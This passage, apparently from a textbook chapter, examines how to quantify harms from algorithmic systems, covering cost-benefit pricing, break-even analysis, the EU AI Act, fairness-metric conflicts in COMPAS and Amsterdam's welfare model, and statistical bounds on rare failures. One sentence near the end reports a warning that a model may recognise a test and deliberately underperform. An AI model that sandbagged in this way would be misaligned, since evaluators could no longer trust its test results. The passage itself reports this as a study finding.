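One response is to break a contested idea into parts that most people accept. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a "Human Impact Scorecard" for AI systems. It draws on the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which evaluates how well people live by what they can do and be, such as staying healthy or associating freely with others. Assessors pick the capabilities that matter for a given use, then choose metrics for each and add descriptions where metrics are lacking. A scorecard for the fraud system might record Irene's missed rent under one capability and the neighbour who avoids her under another.

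A scorecard is more informative than a single grade, and people with different ideas of a good life could agree on much of it. But someone who thinks the letter wronged Irene even if she lost no capability will find it incomplete. Jenkins and Nericcio mention software that removes abusive comments from Facebook, which might prevent suicides but might also suppress legitimate speech. A scorecard keeps its entries separate, so it can list both effects without showing whether the software is worth having.

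### The argument from incommensurability

A wrongful accusation and the money saved by a fraud system present the same problem. The city may know both how many people it accused wrongly and how many euros it recovered. It lacks an exchange rate between them. Philosophers have built a general argument on this kind of case:

1. A rule that trades harms off by number needs a common scale for them.
2. Some harms share no scale, either with each other or with the benefits on offer.
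3. So no such rule can settle those trade-offs.

The first premise is true of any rule that adds and subtracts, but some numerical rules don't need a common scale. If one fraud system recovers more money than another and also accuses fewer honest people, the city can prefer it without knowing the exchange rate between money and wrongful accusations. The city could also cap wrongful accusations at 500 a year and recover as much money as possible within the cap. But officials make the trade-off between the two themselves when they choose a cap of 500 rather than 400.

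Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Economists say that where no scale exists, people can build one from the choices they already make. Sunstein explains that if people will pay at most $90 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies used roughly that figure when Sunstein was writing. The figure is a price for small risks spread over many people, and Sunstein insists that it isn't the price of anyone's life.

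In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argue that money can't meaningfully describe human life, health and nature, and that what people pay as consumers for their own safety is a poor guide to what they would decide together as citizens. Someone who buys a cheaper car with weaker brakes has not agreed to a price at which a factory may poison the neighbours. Cass Sunstein shares some of these doubts. If people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year for bathrooms they can use alone, it would still be absurd to charge them, and Sunstein doubts that $200 is what the access is worth, because having it might improve their lives far more than that figure suggests.

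Sunstein accepts that human goods differ in kind and that a money scale hides the differences. He does not think this is a decisive objection, because the scale is meant to help officials make trade-offs, not to express everything they value. People already spend definite sums on their children, their health and their dignity without thinking these are the same sort of thing. But Sunstein sees limits, and says that someone who explicitly put a money value on a last holiday with a dying spouse would be thinking about the spouse in a way that fits poorly with love.

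If the second premise holds, the conclusion follows, but it applies only to rules that work by number. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable things, which have no common unit, from incomparable things, which can't be compared at all. Even without a common unit, accusing 1,500 honest people to save one euro is plainly worse than leaving them alone, and delaying one person's payment by an hour to save €2 million is plainly better than losing the money.

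Hard cases lie between these extremes. Suppose officials can't say whether a strict system that recovers more money is better than a lenient one that accuses fewer people. If the two were exactly equal, an extra €1,000 recovered would make the strict one better, but officials are often as torn as before. Chang concludes that such options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal. The philosopher John Broome holds instead that "better" is vague in these cases, and Joseph Raz holds that the options are incomparable. On all three accounts, more precise arithmetic won't settle which option is better, so the officials have to choose and give their reasons.

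### Does every choice set a price?

Defenders of quantification reply that officials set a price whether or not they mean to. Suppose the city could keep paying applicants while it investigates them, but would lose €450,000 a year in fraudulent payments it couldn't recover. This would spare the 1,500 people for whom investigators find no fraud from having their payments held. If the city refuses, it has in effect decided that sparing each of them a hold is not worth €300.

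The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only an upper limit, and it describes the decision without justifying it. It is most useful for revealing inconsistency. If the same city spends €2,000 per person correcting wrongful parking fines, someone should explain why it treats a month without income as less important. The reason may be something that money doesn't capture, such as a legal duty that applies in only one case. Or the city may spend more on parking fines because motorists complain more loudly than people on welfare.

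Another reply is that harms without numbers tend to count as zero. A recent US dispute illustrates this. On 12 January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) records that the agency would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because its past practice had given the public "false precision and confidence". The EPA said it would keep counting emissions until it trusted its models enough to price the effects.

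Economists objected that the agency had dropped the dollar figures for benefits but kept them for companies' compliance costs, as Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out. Tonnes of emissions can't replace the missing benefit figures because, according to the Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution*, they provide almost no information about health until someone links them to what people breathe. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that the administration was valuing expected lives saved at zero.

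EPA administrator Lee Zeldin replied that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026). But Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reported that the turbine rule contained no analysis of health benefits. The agency cited uncertainty as its reason for removing the estimate, but it could have shown that uncertainty with a range. Without the estimate, there was no figure for health benefits to compare with the companies' costs.

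Opponents of pricing, such as Ackerman and Heinzerling, have long argued that analysts tend to forget whatever they have not priced. The Center for Effective Government raised the same complaint in *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, about draft federal guidance that would have let unquantified benefits tip a close decision but told agencies not to use them as "trump cards". The group feared that agencies would then count a benefit only if they had first found a way to price it.

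Leaving a value unquantified can also protect it from scrutiny. In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), Stuart Shapiro describes an October 2025 memo from the White House office that reviews regulations. The memo lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including greater private freedom. These benefits are hard to outweigh because nobody has to measure them. How an unquantified value is treated therefore depends largely on who writes the analysis. A city that declines to price wrongful accusations should say how it will take them into account.

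### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis lets officials weigh an unquantified harm against money without putting a price on it. They work out how much the harm would have to be worth to change the decision, then ask whether it is plausibly worth more or less than that. US agencies do this under Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guide to regulatory analysis. The version in force, from 2003, directs analysts to ask how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs would need to be, before a rule's net benefits fell to zero. The president ordered the return of this version in January 2025, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), and OMB rescinded a 2023 revision the following month, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025).

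For the city, the break-even value is the money it would lose by paying people during the investigation, divided by the number of people it would spare:

€450,000 / 1,500 = €300 per person

Sunstein suggests three ways to make such a figure useful. The first is to look for a lower or upper bound. Suppose the city interviews 100 of the 1,500 and finds that the hold cost them an average of €120 in late fees and interest. The city then only has to judge whether everything else, including the fear, the neighbours and the missed heating supplement, is worth at least €180 on average.

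The second is to look for a comparable case that already has a price. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Bindl v Commission*, in which an EU court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to a country outside the EU. If that harm is worth €400, it is hard to argue that several weeks under suspicion and without income are worth less than €180. The comparison is rough, since the transfer was unlawful and the city's holds may not be.

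The answer also depends on the estimate of lost money, which officials may have got wrong:

| Money the city fails to recover | Break-even value per person | Left to justify after €120 in measured costs |
|---|---|---|
| €300,000 | €200 | €80 |
| €450,000 | €300 | €180 |
| €900,000 | €600 | €480 |

In the last row, the remaining amount is more than the court's €400, so the comparison no longer decides the question. An average can also make the question harder. If 1,400 people barely notice the hold and 100 lose their homes, the city can ask whether it would pay €4,500 to prevent an eviction (€450,000 / 100), which most people will find easier to answer.

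Sunstein's third suggestion, for officials who have neither bounds nor comparisons, is to identify the missing information and state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs. The city might write that the holds are justified only if fewer than one in a hundred leads to an eviction. That doesn't show that the holds are justified, but the city can use it to decide what to measure next year.

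A US rule on rear-view cameras shows what officials lose when they skip break-even analysis. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required the cameras in new vehicles, at an expected cost of $546 million to $620 million. It could quantify benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. To justify the difference, it said that the people at risk include very young children, some of whom are run over by their own parents, and that the cameras make parking easier. Sunstein puts the shortfall at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions, and notes that the department did no formal break-even analysis. For the rule to break even at $9 million per death prevented, the unquantified benefits had to be worth as much as preventing about 22 more deaths. Critics can dispute that figure more easily than a list of good reasons.

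Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts attention and money from actual measurement. The city could easily make this mistake by debating what a missed rent payment is worth when it has never counted missed payments.

Break-even analysis partly answers the argument from incommensurability. Officials do not need an exchange rate between the harm and money. They only need to judge whether the harm is worth more or less than a stated sum, and Chang's extreme cases show that people can often do this. If neither option seems better at that sum, officials have learned that the choice is hard, but they still have to make it.

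### Fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

EU law defines AI risk with a formula, but some of the harms it covers have no obvious unit. Article 3(2) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. These harms include damage to fundamental rights, such as dignity, free expression and a fair trial. In its 2021 assessment of the proposed Act, the European Commission said that the effect on these rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

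The Act bans some systems, imposes requirements on those it classes as high-risk, and leaves many others largely alone. If Irene's city were in the EU, its fraud system would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes public authorities' decisions to grant or withdraw benefits. A company whose product is on the list can still avoid the requirements if it judges that the product poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues report that the Commission gave no specific method for calculating risk in its 2021 assessment or its later guidelines.

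One proposed solution starts from the way courts balance rights. An assessor first weighs the possible harm to people's rights against the system's purpose, then weighs the remaining risk against the burden that regulation would place on companies and public bodies. The EU AI Act's treatment of software that infers employees' emotions fits this approach. The Act bans such software in the workplace but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is much the same in both cases, so the purpose must account for the difference.

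Gasiola and colleagues then ask how to bring numbers into this balance. Severity is the hardest part to quantify, because a breach of privacy may leave no visible trace, owners may value their property above its market price, and one system may affect millions of people. Courts do sometimes award money for violations of rights, as in the €400 case, but it makes little sense to put a price on democracy or the rule of law. They therefore suggest grading severity on an ordinal scale. Court rulings could help set the order, since a judge who puts data protection above business freedom in a particular case has ranked the two.

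Even if assessors scored severity in points, multiplying it by probability to get an expected risk can make a rare but terrible harm look minor. Suppose a face-recognition system has a 0.1% chance of helping the police to round up peaceful protesters, a harm scored at 1,000 points. Its expected risk is 1. A chatbot with a 60% chance of being rude to someone, scored at 5 points, has an expected risk of 3, so a regulator who followed these figures would deal with the chatbot first. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach instead, in which the regulator looks at how severe the possible harm is and estimates probabilities only for systems that could do serious harm.

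This is a persuasive reading of the Act. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, however unlikely a particular misuse may be, and a rule based on expected risk could not explain that. Sorting harms by severity also avoids part of the problem of incommensurability, because harms can be ranked without a common unit.

The method has a gap when it is used for calculation. The full procedure starts with the expected risk of a system, takes account of its benefits, the reduction in risk that regulation would bring and the cost of regulating, and then picks the lowest risk class that leaves an acceptable balance. Ordinal grades can't be used in that arithmetic because they rank harms without showing how far apart they are. Gasiola and colleagues say that much of economics treats ordinal preferences as based on cardinal ones, which have actual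 values. But to find those values, economists have to learn how people choose between gambles, such as a moderate harm that is certain and a 10% chance of a severe one, and courts seldom rule on gambles. Some of the studies that Gasiola and colleagues cite space the severity grades geometrically, so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before. As with the risk matrix, a different spacing could reverse the result.

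Looking at severity first can also hide the slow harms that Gasiola and colleagues themselves warn about. A regulator who grades the effect of a single social media post will call it mild and may never estimate how many posts people see. The regulator can avoid this by defining the event before grading it, for example as a year's use by the whole population. But this brings probability and the number of people affected into the first step, which was meant to exclude them.

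For the gravest cases, they propose something closer to an absolute rule: if a system violates the recognised core of a fundamental right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. This rule needs no common scale, because it forbids the trade-off. But they also allow that a very low probability of such a violation may still move the system from banned to regulated. That may well be sensible, since almost any system could conceivably violate someone's core rights. Someone must still decide how low the probability has to be, and the ordinal scale doesn't help with that.

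Gasiola and colleagues are most worried about who does the assessing. A company that collects little data on harm will observe none, and may then report a probability of zero. They call this "risk hacking". The supplier of the city's software could truthfully say that it knows of no evictions if it has never contacted anyone whose payments the city stopped. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, including cautious ones that assume more harm than anyone has observed. The Act, as adopted in 2024, bars suppliers from exempting their own listed systems if those systems profile individuals, as the fraud model does. Suppliers of listed systems that don't profile anyone still make the first judgement about their own products.

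## When valid fairness metrics conflict

A city can choose sound metrics, count carefully and still not know whether its system is fair, because the metrics can conflict. The fraud dashboard shows that investigators confirmed fraud in 25% of selected applicants born abroad and 25% of those born in the country, so selection is equally strong evidence of fraud in either group. But 600 of the 10,000 applicants born abroad (6%) went through an investigation that found no fraud, compared with 900 of the 30,000 born in the country (3%). Applicants born abroad were therefore twice as likely to face such an investigation. Using correct figures, the supplier could cite the equal 25% rates as proof that the system is fair, and a lawyer for immigrants could cite the 6% and 3% as proof that it is unfair.

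### The COMPAS dispute

This argument became famous in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, the US courts' tool for predicting reoffending. Its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial, and matched them with two years of later arrests. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

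| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later rearrested. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The errors therefore tended to favour white defendants over Black defendants.

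Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, compared defendants who had received the same rating. Among those rated higher risk, police rearrested 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants, so the rating indicated a similar likelihood of rearrest for both groups. Northpointe called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ.

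Both sides calculated correctly from the same eight numbers, but they divided by different totals, which are easy to mix up. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of the Black defendants it rated higher risk. The correct figure for that group is 37% (805 of 2,174). The 45% is the share misclassified among Black defendants whom police did not rearrest.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the reporters assembled their dataset had raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the share of higher-risk ratings that prove right, but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica compared. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, though arrests remain an imperfect proxy for crimes.

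### Why the rates can't all match

The statistician Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were arguing over a mathematical constraint. It links four quantities, which an analyst can calculate for each group:

- the base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend;
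- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway;
- the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool fails to flag.

Take a group of *N* people. *pN* of them reoffend, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of those, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

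FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, only the base rate can vary on the right-hand side, and the false positive rate has to vary with it. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 3,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 750 |
| Correct flags (70% of them) | 1,050 | 525 |
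| Wrong flags | 700 | 350 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 16% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in group B. A court could lower group A's false positive rate from 47% to 16%, matching group B's, by ignoring a random two-thirds of the high-risk labels in group A. The remaining labels would still be correct 60% of the time, but the court would miss 77% of reoffenders in group A, compared with 30% in group B. The court could instead make the tool less accurate for group B until that group's false positive rate was also 47%. High-risk labels would then be correct 60% of the time in group A and 33% of the time in group B, and 700 more people would be falsely labelled high-risk, with no benefit to anyone in group A.

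*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three fairness conditions for scores rather than yes-or-no labels. The first is that a score must be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each group. The second is that people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend must too. No score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. When the base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score meets all three, but does not help the court distinguish one person from another.

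Even a score that almost meets the theorem's conditions needs almost perfect prediction or almost equal base rates. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a judge's estimates of risk made without a computer. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of fairness criteria, not just these fixed combinations.

How much unfairness is left depends partly on accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

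imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group shares

Imbalance is a weighted gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted gap between the groups' outcomes among people with the same score. The mean squared error measures how far scores are from actual outcomes. The last term is one group's share of the people who reoffend minus its share of the people who don't. The paper calls the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

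In the example, suppose the court reads a flag as a 60% risk of reoffending and no flag as a 20% risk. These rates are correct for the 6,000 people combined, and the mean squared error is 0.195. Group A makes up 67% of those who reoffend and 40% of those who don't, so the budget is 0.195 times the difference between those shares (0.267), or 0.052. About 0.019 of that comes from the higher scores of group A's non-reoffenders. The other 0.033 comes from people without a flag, of whom 36% reoffend in group A and 11% in group B. The groups' equal PPV doesn't reflect this gap because PPV covers only people with a flag.

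Adjusting a score without changing its accuracy can only move unfairness from one place to another, while making the score more accurate reduces the total. But the equation counts net unfairness, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, and a score with a small total may still be unfair.

### Which error is worse, and for whom

A judge who reads "higher risk" wants to know how often that label is right, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, while a future victim has more reason to care about the false negative rate. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system like COMPAS might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

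The choice also depends on what the court does with a flag. Chouldechova considers a simple policy with a penalty *t*ₗ for people rated low risk and a heavier penalty *t*ₕ for people rated high. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is:

(*t*ₕ − *t*ₗ) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

The Broward County error rates could support a complaint from either Black or white defendants, depending on what a COMPAS rating leads to. If a higher rating meant ten months in jail and a low one meant none, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 4.5 months in jail and white ones 2.3. If a higher rating instead led to a place on a drug treatment programme, the harm would be missing out on treatment. That harm would fall more heavily on white reoffenders, because COMPAS rated 48% of them as low risk.

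Some researchers think error rates are the wrong thing to compare. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that a gap in error rates reflects how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. Suppose a judge detains everyone with a risk above 50%. In one group, 100 people have a 60% risk and 100 have a 20% risk. In another, 50 have a 60% risk and 150 have a 20% risk. The judge applies the same standard to everyone and every estimate is correct, yet the false positive rate is 33% in the first group (40 of 120) and 14% in the second (20 of 140).

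This is a good defence of the judge against a charge of applying a harsher standard to one group, but it assumes that the estimates are right. They won't be if police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct. The defence also offers little to a defendant who would not have reoffended but is jailed because people with similar records often do. People may disagree about whether that is an injustice or an unavoidable consequence of acting on risk, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

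### Changing outcomes as well as predictions

The conflict may be less severe than the theorems suggest. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting metrics once the researchers allowed small disparities. This is plausible where base rates are close. For example, if two groups have base rates of 50% and 45%, the same false negative rate of 30%, and predictive values of 62% and 58%, their false positive rates are 43% and 41%, and few people would object to such gaps.

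In ProPublica's data from Broward County, the base rates of recidivism were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS's overall positive predictive value (61%) and false negative rate (37%) had applied to both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained.

A more ambitious reply is that base rates can change. People may change their behaviour when they know an algorithm will judge them. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) models an employer whose hiring policy affects how much workers invest in their skills. As new workers replace old ones, a suitable policy can bring two groups to the same level of productivity, and the metrics then no longer conflict.

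In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) describe a way to equalise both error rates and predictive values without waiting for the differences between groups to fade. The institution first randomises some decisions so that both groups have the same error rates. It then adjusts the stakes, meaning the reward or penalty attached to a decision, until members of both groups comply equally often. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the predictive values match too. However, the same decision may then carry different consequences for different groups. If one group finds it harder to comply with a rule, for example, its members might face a fine of €200 where others face €100.

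Penn and Patty point out that people already accept something similar in means-tested benefits and in fines that rise with income. A fine that depended on nationality would be much harder to defend. Penn and Patty acknowledge that the judgement about errors therefore becomes a judgement about consequences. They also identify many circumstances in which equal stakes are compatible with the other fairness criteria, so it isn't always necessary to give up equal stakes.

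These models fit tax compliance better than the case of Irene Dacosta, whose employer would go on paying her in arrears whatever the penalty. Where a gap in base rates comes from how police make arrests, stronger incentives for defendants do not address its cause. Changing a population's behaviour also takes years, and an official with a list of applicants has to decide this week. But officials can immediately apply the idea of reducing the difference between the penalties, which in Chouldechova's formula shrinks the gap between the groups by the same proportion. If the city kept paying applicants while it investigated them, the 6% and 3% would stay the same but matter much less.

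### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare algorithm with most of this in mind. In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the result, available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave them several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

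Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes.

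Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens on four metrics:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
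| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

These figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones merited investigation, so the base rates differed, as in Broward County. The city chose to equalise the share of all applications in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong, because it considered that metric too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

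That choice is defensible, but it doesn't equalise the false positive rate. With these base rates, if the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, applicants with nothing to investigate would have had a 37% chance of being flagged if they were non-Dutch and a 28% chance if they were Dutch.

The city tested the model on past applications, and its experts rechecked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

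To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much weight each past case had in its training. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen metric, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. Lighthouse Reports calls the first of these trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, but the theorems only rule out equality on every metric at once. Elzayn and Goldin show that a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

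Meanwhile the city had consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent the people affected. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022, before the bias tests, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

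Arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a model catches 70% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,600 applications, it would flag about 34 fraudulent and 155 honest ones, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags should have been wrong. Even so, none of the city's fairness metrics addressed whether it was proportionate to subject so many people to an algorithm to find so few cases.

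The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was too much emotion in the group for it ever to approve. But the council's view does not seem unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study of benefit recipients, which found that even a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of it. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, credits the council with "valuable input" in its short project description but does not mention that the council asked the city to stop.

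The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, which ran from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

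A pilot of this size can't measure such gaps precisely. If it had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 98 of the women and 80 of the men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. De Koning wanted roughly another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

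The city stopped because of what the metrics showed. They also showed the direction of its caseworkers' bias, and a reversal that nobody could have spotted by reading individual files. But the city had to choose a definition of fairness before it could test for bias, and the tests could not establish whether it should score welfare applicants at all. The council raised that question a year before the pilot, and city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who do not claim benefits they are entitled to, which might have found Irene's heating supplement.

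Stopping the pilot left the screening to the caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

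## Estimating risks that have no track record

Amsterdam could count its model's wrong flags because the model made many of them, but there are no cases to count for a failure that has never happened, such as an AI system helping criminals shut down a country's power grid. An assessor can still test a system many times to see whether it fails, or break a possible disaster into steps and estimate how likely each one is.

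### The rule of three

Suppose a national tax office tests a chatbot 3,000 times and it never reveals another taxpayer's data. If *p* is the true probability of a disclosure in one use, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest *p* that fits the results reasonably well, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the answer is close to:

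*p* = 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would come out clean.

If taxpayers use the chatbot ten million times a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 disclosures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to one disclosure in ten million uses, the office would need 30 million clean tests. Greater confidence would take more. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% the 3 becomes about 4.6.

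Medical researchers use the rule to plan drug studies. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, so they also followed patients who had not taken it. The tax office could likewise find out how often its human staff disclose data.

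*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reports "no serious adverse effects" to also say how hard they looked. If the tax office's reviewers notice only half of all disclosures, 3,000 apparently clean tests put the upper bound on the disclosure rate at 1 in 500.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of AI often are not. Engineers may write 30 prompts and generate 100 rewordings of each. If the chatbot responds the same way to every rewording of a prompt, they have effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

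The tests must also represent real use. Ordinary questions reveal little about an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Attackers may spend more on computing than testers did. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite simulated cyberattacks in which AI models did up to 59% better with ten times the computing budget, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. They also warn that a model may recognise a test and underperform. When the developer updates the model, the earlier results apply to a version that is no longer in use.

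### Estimating a disaster from its parts

Some industries must show that failures are rarer than testing alone can establish. US aviation guidance requires that failures preventing a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours (cited in Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). By the rule of three, demonstrating this with a single aircraft would take about 340,000 years of continuous flight without such a failure. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down.

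The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first large-scale use of this approach, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Its analysts used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a loss of cooling, and traces back the combinations of faults that could cause it. By combining the probabilities, the analysts estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Experience alone could not have supported that figure, since even 300 years of operation without a meltdown would only have given an upper bound of 1 in 100 per year.

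Murray and colleagues adapt the approach to AI in six steps, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks.

They start by choosing scenarios from 560 possible combinations of types of attacker, target and method, keeping a small number that are plausible and mostly have precedents. This favours attacks that have happened before, which they think may be justified for forecasts of the next 12 months.

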